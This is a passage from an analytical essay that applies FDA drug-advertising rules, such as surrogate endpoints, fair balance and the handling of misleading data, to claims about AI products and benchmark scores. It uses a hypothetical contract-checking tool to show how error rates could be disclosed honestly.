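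The other kind is the surrogate endpoint, a measurement in patients that stands in for the outcome they care about, as blood pressure does for strokes. Surrogates can shorten trials by years, but they can also mislead badly. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed those beats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1991) reported a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 1,498 such patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo, so the drugs made death more likely even though they suppressed a predictor of it.

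The FDA still accepts surrogates. Under its accelerated approval rules, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the FDA generally expects a further trial to confirm the benefit. The company must also send the FDA its promotional material before using it, a stricter rule than usual.

A typical benchmark score is closer to the laboratory result, since it comes from testing the model alone. It could serve as a surrogate if someone showed that products with higher scores served their users better, and that raising a product's score improved it in use. The second condition is harder to meet, and the heart drugs failed it. A vendor can raise a score by training on the kind of question the benchmark contains, without making the product better at other work.

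Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, an Oxford-led trial. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and where to seek care. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Some users left out important symptoms, and some received the right suggestion but didn't take it up.

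The models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024. Current models have more medical knowledge, but these already had enough to score nearly 95%, so more knowledge would not have closed most of the gap. A better model might question users more carefully, but a vendor could only show that by testing it with users. The participants were acting out scenarios, so real patients might do better or worse. Either way, a vendor that had only the 94.9% figure and told the public its chatbot "identifies your condition 95% of the time" would be doing what the regulation forbids drug companies to do with test-tube results.

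The contract checker's test has the same gap because no shopkeeper took part. More than half of the checker's flags are false alarms, and people who see many false alarms start to ignore them. If shopkeepers acted on only 60% of the correct flags, they would deal with about 59% of their risky clauses (0.99 × 0.6), but the checker's score would still be 99%.

Benchmark scores can also differ from experts' judgments. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix real bugs in open-source software and pass if the fix satisfies automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written fixes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their rejecting some human-written fixes. The tests check whether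 the code works, but maintainers also have to look after it once it is merged.

The latest models show a similar contrast, though the evidence is much weaker. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on an index that combines several benchmarks. Ten days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that most feedback on the model was negative. He wrote that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. People with complaints may be more likely to post, so this feedback is a reason to run a proper study of users but can't replace one.

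### The regulation's list of misleading uses of data

Section 202.1(e)(6) of FDA's drug advertising regulation lists twenty practices that make an advertisement misleading, and (e)(7) lists thirteen that may do so. These practices often involve accurate data. Several concern page layout, but many of the others would apply to AI advertisements with a few words changed. The FTC can already act against the same conduct under its general ban on deception, but AI vendors have no comparable list to read before they write an advertisement.

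One item forbids companies from making a drug look safer than it is through "selective presentation" of published information. Selective presentation of AI results is often harder to spot because the unfavorable results are never published. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few favored companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In the paper's simulation, a company that tested ten versions and kept the best gained about 100 points. The researchers then entered their own private versions and found that a company could gain even by testing identical versions.

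Even when all versions are equally good, picking the highest score can overstate performance, because each score contains some luck and the highest of ten is probably a lucky one. Suppose the contract checker's vendor builds ten versions that would each find 97% of risky clauses in the long run, and tests each on 500. A version will miss 15 on average, but the luckiest of the ten will typically miss only nine or ten, so the vendor can advertise 98% for a product that finds 97%. To avoid this, the vendor could retest the highest-scoring version on clauses that none of the ten had seen. It could also state how many versions it tried.

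Choosing which benchmarks to report has a similar effect. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, it published no result on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work. The omission doesn't prove that OpenAI had a result, or that the result was bad. OpenAI was also more open about unflattering figures than POM was about its two larger trials. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, OpenAI's own tables ranked the model fourth on Artificial Analysis's index and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

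The regulation also bars advertisements from using favorable information that "contrary and more credible recent information" has since invalidated. In AI this can happen within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* shows Claude Opus 5 with the highest listed score on ARC-AGI-3 in late July 2026, at about 30%. By September 2, GPT-6 had passed 99%. A July advertisement calling Opus 5 the leader would have become false by the time many customers read it. Because the FTC judges an advertisement by what readers understand from it, the vendor would need to date the claim or take it down.

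A company also may not present a study on "normal individuals" without disclosing that they were healthy, unless the drug is meant for healthy people. Benchmarks often use the equivalent of healthy volunteers. If the 500 clauses in the contract checker's test came from clean, typed documents, the 99% would measure its accuracy only on documents like those. Shopkeepers photograph contracts on their phones, lose the last page and write changes in the margin.

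Another problem arises when a company pools "insignificant or dissimilar studies" in a way that makes them look like one large, sound study. Suppose the vendor extends its test and gets these results.

| Type of contract | Risky clauses tested | Found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 500 | 495 | 99% |
| Lease | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Employment | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| All | 550 | 523 | 95% |

The claim "Finds 95% of risky clauses across three types of contract" is arithmetically correct, but it would badly mislead a shopkeeper with a lease, because supply contracts make up 91% of the sample. An index like Artificial Analysis's also combines dissimilar tests, but it is meant for comparing models in general and is published with many of the separate results. Its score would become misleading if a vendor put it beside a product for reading leases.

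Under the regulation, an advertisement may be misleading if it uses statistical significance to support a claim that lacks clinical significance. A very large test can make a trivial difference statistically significant. If an old version of the checker finds 99.0% of 50,000 risky clauses and a new version finds 99.2% of another 50,000, the difference is highly significant (p is about 0.001), and the vendor could truthfully advertise a "statistically proven improvement." For a shopkeeper whose contracts contain ten risky clauses a year, the new version would catch one more every fifty years. The difference might matter to a bank that processes a million clauses, so its practical significance depends on the buyer.

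Several shorter items carry over with little change.

| Item in 202.1 | Practice in a drug advertisement | Equivalent for an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| (e)(6)(viii) | Quoting an authority's praise without its unfavorable findings on the same subject | Quoting one good result from an outside evaluator's mixed report |
| (e)(6)(x) | Citing literature that does not support the claim | Citing a coding benchmark for a claim about legal work |
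| (e)(7)(iii) | Searching finished data for findings the study can't soundly support | Choosing which questions count after seeing the scores |
| (e)(7)(iv) | Drawing graphs that distort differences | Starting a bar chart at 90% so that a one-point lead looks large |
| (e)(7)(vi) | Explaining how a drug works as if experts had settled the matter | Stating as fact that a model "reasons like a lawyer" |

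### Leaked test questions

The list omits one of the worst faults in AI testing because that fault doesn't arise in drug trials. An AI model learns from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, where people also publish benchmark questions and their answers. A model trained on this material may repeat the answers without being able to solve similar problems.

Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote more than a thousand new problems to match a popular arithmetic benchmark in style and difficulty, then compared models' scores on the two sets. Some models' accuracy fell by as much as 8%, and models that were better at reproducing the old questions tended to fall further. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Leakage therefore inflated scores unevenly,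 which makes it hard for a buyer to correct for.

Searching the training text for copied questions can miss reworded ones. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions. The model reached GPT-4's level on three major benchmarks, although a standard check for copied text found none.

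Noze describes a much larger fall for GPT-6 Astra, which went from 100% on a hacking benchmark to 39% when testers rebuilt the benchmark without historical vulnerabilities. The model may have learned the old vulnerabilities from attackers and defenders discussing them at length online. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder, and the two scores can't separate those explanations. Either way, advertising the 100% would be a problem, because a buyer worried about hacking wants to know how the model does on flaws that nobody has written up yet.

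Keeping the questions secret is the usual remedy, and ARC Prize withholds part of each benchmark for this reason. But outsiders can't check a test whose questions they can't see, a problem that *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* examines. Buyers can't tell whether the hidden tasks resemble their own work, and they have to trust whoever holds them. They get better evidence when an independent organization holds the questions and publishes a few examples than when a vendor holds its own.

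The contract checker's vendor could have this problem without knowing it. If it built the checker on another company's general-purpose model and took its test contracts from public filings, the model may have been trained on those contracts, and perhaps on lawyers' commentary about them. Scores on contracts signed after the model's training ended, or on private ones that customers agreed to share, would be safer evidence.

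### The conditions of the test

On November 17, 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It also scored 70.3% on the same benchmark. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both scores are correct, and they differ because of the software around the model.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment how each game works and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many moves the player needs compared with a human baseline, so 70.3% doesn't mean the model solved 70.3% of the games. People can solve all of them, yet OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

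ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups using the earlier model. The standard setup gives every company's model the same plain interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it chooses to write. The other, a provider adapter, uses features that the model's developer designed for it. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. With reasoning set to "low", it scored 17.5% and 98.0% respectively. The same model therefore scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on the setup and the amount of reasoning the testers allowed, and a buyer might never hear about either choice.

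The choice of setup can even reverse a ranking. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's main results table uses GPT-6.2's higher score, 100%, and lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore each advertise the better model on ARC-AGI-3 and cite a genuine score as support.

OpenAI has a serious argument for its own setup. In July it found that its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which had scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software, scored 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI's own products use those settings, so the higher score is arguably the better guide to what its customers get. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings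 keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are sound. The adapter score suits a claim about how a model performs in its maker's products, and the standard score suits a claim that it beats a rival. Comparing GPT-5.6's 7.8% in July with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in September would be misleading, because the first score came from the standard setup and the second from the adapter. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

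Under the drug list, an advertisement is misleading if it cites studies without disclosing that the results may be due to "concomitant therapy", meaning another treatment the patients were taking at the same time. Benchmark results may similarly be due to the adapter, a search tool, or a program that double-checks the model's work. When GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code in an experiment, ARC Prize described the results as the "combined performance of the model and its tools".

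The other item bars companies from using favorable data from patients who took a dose other than the one on the label. A reasoning setting is much like a dose. If the contract checker's vendor ran its test at the highest setting, with ten minutes and a few dollars of computing per contract, but sold the product at a faster, cheaper setting, the 99% would come from a version that customers can't buy.

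A vendor can state these conditions briefly: "100% on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning kept between moves; 70.3% on the standard setup." OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that "Astra also saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the setup. Whether that would count as deceptive is debatable. ARC Prize published both figures on launch day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and many of the announcement's readers were developers who knew where to look. The same sentence would be much harder to defend in an advertisement to small businesses.

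Good labeling wouldn't make the score evidence of how well a product reviews contracts. ARC Prize itself cautions that the benchmark is narrow, with games that follow fixed rules toward fixed goals, and that it doesn't represent the complexity of the real world. A vendor selling a contract reviewer built on GPT-6.2 Astra could report the 100% score accurately and fully, but it would still have to test the product on contracts.

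### When the vendor changes the model

Under 21 CFR 314.70, a drug company generally needs the FDA's approval before selling a version of an approved drug with a changed formula, even if only the inactive ingredients are different. It can make smaller changes after giving notice, and report the most minor ones once a year. The results of a ten-year-old trial can therefore still apply to the drug sold today. If a change alters the label, the company must promptly revise its advertising to match.

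AI vendors often change their products, usually without asking permission. In ARC Prize's results, the September build of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and the October build scored 78.1%. Other changes make a model worse. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested two versions of GPT-4 on telling prime numbers from composite ones. The March version got 84% right and the June version 51%, about what guessing would achieve. Customers were using both under the name GPT-4. The researchers linked the drop partly to the June version's weaker response to an instruction to reason step by step, so a customer who phrased the question differently might have seen a different result.

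Under the law of substantiation, a test run before an update is evidence about a product that the vendor no longer sells. A company that leaves an advertisement running is still making the claim and still needs evidence for it, so an update puts the vendor's 99% claim in doubt even if the advertisement stays the same. The contract checker's vendor may not control when updates happen. If it rents a general-purpose model from another company, that company may replace the model on its own schedule, and the checker will then behave differently.

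The simplest remedy is to state the version and date in the claim, as in "Version 4 found 99% of risky clauses in a test of 500 from supply contracts, March 2026." Readers would know what the figure describes, and a vendor that had moved on to version 6 would have an obvious reason to test again. Developers already give some builds dated names, which makes this practical and lets a business keep using the build it tested.

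Deciding which changes call for a new test is more difficult. The FDA can sort changes by size because chemists know fairly well which ones are likely to affect a patient. Software engineers are much less able to predict which changes will matter. Replacing the underlying model is plainly a major change, but adding one sentence to the instructions that tell the checker what counts as risky could affect results just as much. It makes more sense to sort changes by their effects, which requires running the test after nearly every update. The checker is inexpensive to retest, and doing so would catch a serious decline. A new version with a true detection rate of 97% would miss 15 of the 500 risky clauses on average, with only about a 7% chance of missing fewer than ten. But a fall from 99% to 98.5% would easily go unnoticed.

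A test also becomes less reliable with reuse. After the first run, the engineers know which five clauses the checker missed and will fix those. The next version may then score 100% because they adjusted it to these 500 clauses, which is leakage through the engineers instead of the training text. The vendor needs a second set of clauses that the engineers never see, and has to replace it from time to time. Updates can also introduce new errors. A version that still scores 99% may miss five different clauses, and a shopkeeper who has learned which clauses the checker handles well couldn't tell that this had changed.

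## Stating risks and errors alongside benefits

A vendor with a sound test can still choose which results to advertise. The contract checker's vendor advertises the 99% and leaves out the false alarms. A drug company can't do that, because FDA regulations have required risk information in prescription drug advertisements since 1963. The FDA, the industry and consumer groups still disagree about how much of it an advertisement should contain.

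### The fair balance rule

Section 202.1(e)(5)(ii) of the FDA's advertising regulation requires a fair balance between information about a drug's effectiveness and its risks. An advertisement that presents effectiveness "in greater scope, depth, or detail" than the statute requires must balance it with a true summary of side effects and contraindications. An advertisement does not violate the rule if its true risk information is "comparable in depth and detail with the claims for effectiveness or safety."

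The more a company says about a drug's benefits, the more it therefore has to say about the risks. A company that describes a benefit with a percentage and a graph has to say more about side effects than one that only names the disease its drug treats. The regulation sets no ratio of words or seconds, so whether the risk information is "comparable" is a matter of judgment.

The fair balance requirement applies whenever a drug advertisement makes a substantial benefit claim, and the FDA doesn't have to show that the missing information misled anyone. FTC law has nothing quite like it, since it requires sellers to disclose a drawback only where leaving it out would mislead buyers.

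Companies can't satisfy the rule by adding accurate small print to a misleading headline. Section 202.1(e)(3)(i) requires the headline itself to include the qualification, which can be short if each page also points prominently to a fuller discussion elsewhere in the advertisement.

Section 202.1(e)(3)(iii) requires companies to name each specific side effect in the label that is relevant to the advertised use. A company can't write "blood dyscrasias" in place of three named blood disorders unless the label groups them that way.

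Errors are an AI product's closest equivalent to side effects, though the match isn't exact. A painkiller's relief and the stomach bleeding it may cause are separate effects, whereas the contract checker's 99% detection rate and its 1% miss rate are one fact stated two ways. False alarms are a separate fact, since a program could detect every risky clause by flagging every clause in the contract. For AI, then, fair balance would mostly concern errors that the headline figure doesn't count.

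### Print, television and the 2023 standards

In print, a company meets its duty to state risks with a "brief summary," which generally covers every risk in the label and can run to several pages. Markell, Odouard and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Perceptions of Safety Information in Direct-to-Consumer Print Advertisements for Alzheimer Drugs*, point out that companies don't have to highlight the severe risks within it.

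Television and radio advertisements must include a "major statement" of the drug's main side effects and contraindications, at least partly spoken. They must also contain the brief summary, unless the company makes "adequate provision" for people to get the full label some other way. Nearly every company chooses adequate provision, which is why American drug commercials end with a website or telephone number. According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the option has been in the regulation since 1969, but companies made little use of it until the FDA explained in 1997 that they could satisfy it by referring people to a website, a toll-free number, a print advertisement running at the same time, or a doctor.

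A company can technically include a major statement and still make it hard to follow. In 2007 Congress required companies to present it in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner," and the FDA took until 2023 to define the phrase. FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023) set five standards:

1. The language is consumer-friendly and easy to understand.
2. The audio is at least as understandable as the rest of the advertisement in volume, articulation and pacing.
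3. On television, the key words appear as text while the voice speaks them.
4. The size, contrast and placement of that text make it easy to read.
5. Nothing else in the advertisement is likely to interfere with comprehension while the statement runs.

The standards govern how companies present risks and leave the list of risks unchanged. Companies had to comply by November 20, 2024.

The FDA's own experiment, the Distraction Study, supported some of this. Viewers understood the risks better when they saw and heard them at the same time. But the study found no evidence that cheerful images, or images at odds with the spoken warning, made understanding worse. The FDA kept its fifth standard on the strength of other research, so the case for on-screen text is stronger than the case against distracting images.

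An AI vendor could apply the same standards to a demonstration video. If the narrator tells shopkeepers that the contract checker catches 99% of risky clauses, the narrator should also tell them, at the same speed, that it flags one harmless clause in five. Putting the false-alarm rate in gray text at the bottom of the screen while the program circles a hidden penalty would fail several of the five standards.

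### The plan to end adequate provision

In September 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would abolish adequate provision and, on the same day, announced a wave of enforcement letters to drug companies. HHS, the FDA's parent department, calls the provision a "loophole" that lets companies recite a vague statement and hide the rest elsewhere. It argues that the boom in consumer advertising after 1997 confused patients, encouraged them to demand unsuitable drugs and wasted public money. Among other studies, it cites one in which exposure to commercials for statins, which lower cholesterol, raised low-risk patients' odds of starting the drugs by 16–22%. HHS presents the change as a return to the rules before 1997, when companies rarely advertised drugs on television because reading out the safety information took so long.

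People who worked on the 1997 policy reject the word "loophole." Paul Kim, who was at the FDA while it considered the issue, told the trade publication BioSpace that the agency expected someone to challenge a ban and win, which would have left it with no control. Lucy Rose, who wrote the FDA's 1999 guidance, also says the government is misdescribing the requirements. She suggested that companies add QR codes that link to fuller safety information and keep the existing warnings for the roughly 10% of Americans without smartphones.

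Critics mainly predict that the rule would end most television advertising for drugs. Jason Cober, who spent 18 years as lead project manager in the FDA's drug promotion office, told Eglovitch (2026), in *Experts*, that the brief summary for a drug with very few risks might fit into a commercial, but that most would not. The administration said the change "does not constitute a ban," according to Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026). Yet in its regulatory agenda, the FDA anticipates "a decrease or cessation of product advertising," as quoted in Zywicki's (2026) *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*, an opinion piece against the rule.

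The FDA itself has argued against exhaustive lists. Levy and Wasserstein (2026), in *Coming Soon*, quote its earlier advice that a consumer brief summary should cover "the most important risk information rather than an exhaustive list of risks." That advice was about print, which people can read at their own pace. It seems to apply even more to television, because viewers can't slow down a commercial.

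Public Citizen, a consumer group, wants to go further than the administration and petitioned the FDA in July 2026 to ban consumer drug advertising. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs* gives the group's reason, which is that neither new regulations nor tougher enforcement could adequately reduce the harm. The government's evidence fits a ban better than it fits the planned rule. The statin study suggests that drug commercials change what patients take, but it doesn't show that longer risk statements would have reversed that change. If the planned rule reduced unsuitable prescribing, it would probably do so by making commercials too expensive to run.

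The FDA's agenda scheduled the proposed rule for December 2026, though Eglovitch notes that the FDA doesn't always keep to its agenda. On November 11 Zywicki described the rule as "still in the early stages." A public comment period, typically 60 to 90 days, would follow publication, so adequate provision was still the law at the start of December.

### Experiments on risk statements

A risk statement can be complete without telling people how likely each side effect is. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives the example of Abilify, an antipsychotic drug that companies also advertised as an add-on treatment for depression. In the two trials behind that use, 25% of patients on the drug developed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, compared with 4% on placebo. The advertisement listed akathisia with headache and nausea, but the only frequency it gave was "more than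 10%" for the whole list.

The advertisement didn't give any figures for the benefit either. The FDA reads the statutory word "effectiveness" to mean what a drug is for, so a company can satisfy the rule without saying how well the drug works. Schwartz and Woloshin had found that only 13% of drug advertisements in popular magazines gave any data on benefit, and those that did often made it sound larger than it was. One for Lipitor, a statin, said that the drug cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half," which meant a fall from 2.8% to 1.5% over four years. AI advertising, by contrast, tends to give exact figures for success and a vague phrase about errors. But a vendor that advertises "half as many hallucinations" without giving the original rate can mislead in the same way as the Lipitor advertisement.

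Schwartz and Woloshin's alternative, the drug facts box, is a one-page table that gives the chance of each important outcome with and without the drug. They tested it in a series of studies:

| People in the study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 231 | Advertisements with a facts box, or standard ones | 68% against 31% chose the better of two heartburn drugs |
| 2,944 | A short explanation of surrogate outcomes, or none | 71% against 59% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol |
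| Same trial | A short explanation about the safety of new drugs, or none | 53% against 34% chose an equally effective older drug over a new one |

These are large effects for so little text. Both researchers owned shares in Informulary, a company they had founded, and declared this conflict of interest, but they assigned people to the groups at random. The heart attack result is particularly relevant to benchmark scores, which are surrogates at best. Stating this next to the score might help buyers in the same way.

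Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues (2018), in *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure*, studied how long the risk statement should be. They showed 1,500 adults who reported having depression, insomnia or high cholesterol, 500 for each condition, one of four versions of a television advertisement. Some versions had the usual risk statement, and others included only the risks that were serious or that a patient could do something about. Some also told viewers that the advertisement didn't mention every risk. People who heard the shorter statement remembered the risks better and recognized the benefits better. Between 63% and 70% recognized the notice about missing risks, which didn't interfere with their understanding of the rest.

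Public Citizen objected to the FDA's plans to shorten the list of risks. It called a study that the agency had commissioned for this purpose flawed and too narrow, and argued for keeping every risk that companies currently disclose while giving the severe ones more prominence. Its worry about dropping risks is reasonable, since somebody has to choose which ones to drop, and a dropped risk may matter to a particular patient. But that worry is a weaker argument for reading out the whole label. If people remember less from the present list than from a shorter one, a list many times as long is unlikely to help them, although the experiment didn't test one that long.

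### Notices that a chatbot can make mistakes

Most people who use AI have seen a warning near the text box that the chatbot can make mistakes and that they should check important information. This risk statement is true and always there, but it would fail the drug regulation for much the same reason that "blood dyscrasias" does. It uses one general term in place of specific errors, such as invented citations or misread tables, and gives no idea of how often they occur.

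The same warning appears whether the user asks for a limerick or a drug dose. Because it never varies, it doesn't help people judge when to be more careful, and they have good reason to ignore it.

Adequate provision lets a short statement refer people elsewhere for the details, but it works only because a full label exists. The notice "Check important information" is hard to defend on the same grounds, because it leaves users to work out where and how to check.

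Some developers publish something closer to a label, called a system card or model card, which describes a model's tests and known faults and can include error rates that the advertising lacks. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the launch announcement reported that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than the earlier o1 on difficult real-world tasks, as judged by outside experts. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reported that on PersonQA, a test of factual questions about people, o3 gave false answers 33% of the time and o1 only 16%. These findings can both be true, since PersonQA aims to provoke hallucinations, and o3 also gave more correct answers because it attempted more of the questions. But readers of the announcement learned that errors had fallen, and had to open a technical document to learn that one kind had doubled. Under fair balance, the announcement would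 have had to include the contrary result alongside its claim about errors.

System cards also differ from drug labels in who approves them. Drug companies write their own labels, as Schwartz and Woloshin point out, but the FDA must approve the text before the drug goes on sale. An AI developer usually decides alone what its card includes.

Chatbots can also include warnings in their answers, but in medicine they have largely stopped doing so. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, then searched the outputs for disclaimers, such as a statement that the model isn't a doctor. The share of outputs with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

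The study measured whether answers included a disclaimer, so it doesn't show that users were harmed. Newer models make fewer medical mistakes, and a stock disclaimer attached to a quarter of answers, whether right or wrong, gave users little information about any particular answer. But it did remind them that no doctor had looked at their case. Someone who photographs a mole and gets a fluent paragraph back now has less to remind them of that than in 2023, when the answers were worse and the warnings more frequent.

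The FDA may address part of this problem, because the HHS plan includes extending the FDA's oversight of drug promotion to "AI-generated health content and chatbot interactions." That would probably cover a drug company's own chatbot, but a general-purpose chatbot that recommends a medicine unprompted, with no drug company involved, is much further from what the FDA has regulated as promotion.

### Rewriting the contract checker's advertisement

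The contract checker's vendor could put its test results into an honest advertisement of about the same size:

> The AI tool was tested only on supply contracts. It found 495 of 500 risky clauses but also flagged 600 of 3,000 harmless ones, so only 45% of its flags were real risks.

The revised claim drops the comparison with a senior lawyer because the vendor has no evidence for it. The rest describes the errors as specifically as the successes, as the "comparable in depth and detail" standard requires. The qualification about supply contracts comes first, not in a footnote.

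This version is probably less attractive but more useful. A shopkeeper who reads it knows that a flag is a reason to look at a clause, not to panic. The shopkeeper can be more confident about the clauses the checker doesn't flag, because only five of the 2,405 it left unflagged in the test were risky, or about one in 480.

Even the 45% needs care, because it depends on how many risky clauses the test contained. One clause in seven was risky in the vendor's sample. If r is the share of clauses that are risky, and the checker keeps its 99% detection rate and its 20% false alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

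0.99r / (0.99r + 0.20(1 − r))

| Share of clauses that are risky | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 7 (the vendor's test) | 45% |
| 1 in 20 | 21% |
| 1 in 50 | 9% |

A shopkeeper whose suppliers mostly use fair contracts could find that nine flags in ten are false alarms, and would feel cheated by an advertisement that put the share at 45%. The vendor might then prefer to print the 20% false alarm rate, the share of harmless clauses wrongly flagged, because it doesn't depend on the mix of clauses. But that figure sounds mild, and few readers would work out from it that most flags can be wrong. If vendors were free to choose, they would pick whichever figure made the product look better, as Lipitor's maker did in its advertisement.

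A facts box avoids the choice by describing a whole contract. For a supply contract with 100 clauses, 14 of them risky, it would look like this:

| | With the checker | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Risky clauses found | About 14 | Not tested |
| Harmless clauses wrongly flagged | About 17 | Not tested |
| Risky clauses missed | About 1 in every 7 contracts | Not tested |

The vendor has no figures for the right-hand column. Schwartz and Woloshin's box compares people who took the drug with people who didn't, but the vendor never asked shopkeepers to read the same contracts without the checker. They might have found 13 of the 14 risky clauses, or only four. Until someone tests this, a buyer can't tell how much the checker adds.

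### The prescriber and the buyer

Drug law can tolerate short risk statements partly because a patient needs a doctor to prescribe the drug, and the doctor has training, the full label and some knowledge of the patient. Kim used the legal phrase "learned intermediaries" for these doctors. Their role is why the commercials tell viewers to ask a doctor.

Doctors are an imperfect safeguard. *Adherence of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals to FDA Guidelines* examined 83 advertisements aimed at doctors and found that 48 of them, or 58%, didn't quantify the drug's serious risks. Labels can also leave out serious risks. Schwartz and Woloshin report that the label for the cancer drug Zometa warned that twice the approved dose damaged the kidneys, but didn't mention that deaths in the trials had risen from 19% to 33% at that dose. HHS cites research finding that doctors were 17 times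 more likely to prescribe a drug when the patient asked for it, and the FDA acknowledges that doctors have little time with each patient. Even so, someone other than the seller has to agree before the patient gets the drug, and Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, note that the doctor remains legally responsible for the decision.

Some business buyers of AI have someone in roughly the position of a prescribing doctor. If a law firm uses an AI contract checker, a lawyer reads each flagged clause, knows what an unlimited guarantee means and is responsible to the client for the advice. Referring that lawyer to a full test report would work about as well as referring a doctor to a drug's label.

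A large company might rely on its purchasing department, which can demand the vendor's data and try the program on the company's own contracts. But unlike a doctor, who decides again for each patient, the department decides once for everybody. An employee who opens the program two years later may never have seen the report, and the program may have changed by then.

The shopkeeper has no expert to help, and neither do most members of the public who ask a chatbot about a rash or a tenancy. The Oxford-led trial of medical chatbots suggests that people don't manage well on their own, since those who used a chatbot did no better than those who didn't. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 77 million American adults would struggle with tasks such as following a prescription drug label, and a link to a 100-page system card won't help many of them.

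Nonprescription medicines carry a standard "Drug Facts" panel that lists uses, warnings and directions in a fixed order. The FDA generally allows a drug to be sold without a prescription only if ordinary people can use it safely by relying on the label. For AI sold to the public, this panel is a better model than the television drug commercial. A vendor selling only to law firms could reasonably give a short statement of errors and a link to the details, but one selling to shopkeepers should put a similar panel on the page where they pay.

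### If nobody reads the warning

One objection is that people will ignore the box, just as they accept terms of service unread and throw away the leaflets in medicine packets. Requiring companies to print error rates may only add to the clutter.

The experiments don't fully answer this. Their participants had agreed to look at an advertisement and answer questions about it, so they surely paid more attention than someone who sees one while doing something else. The 68% who chose the better heartburn drug is best read as what a facts box can achieve when people look at it, and even then nearly a third didn't choose the better drug.

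But the experiments show that some warnings work better than others, so the objection is wrong to treat them all alike. In Betts and colleagues' trial, people took in more when the advertisement contained less information, and in Schwartz and Woloshin's, they made better choices when it gave them numbers in a table. Evidence that nobody reads long, vague warnings supports using short, specific ones and putting them where people make the decision. A shopkeeper may skip the sales page but will read the flag, so the checker could print beside each flag that more than half of such flags in the vendor's test were false alarms.

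Disclosure can also influence vendors. A vendor that has to print "45%" next to "99%" has a good reason to reduce false alarms, and rivals and reviewers will compare the figures even if shopkeepers don't. But disclosure can do harm if a vendor treats the notice as permission to sell a poor product and blames the customer for not checking, so a warning should never replace evidence that the product works.

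A vendor can also test whether readers understand its warning. It could show the advertisement to 200 shopkeepers for as long as they would normally look at it, take it away, and ask how many of the next ten flags they expect to be real problems. If most of them say nine, the vendor has to rewrite the advertisement, even if it is accurate.

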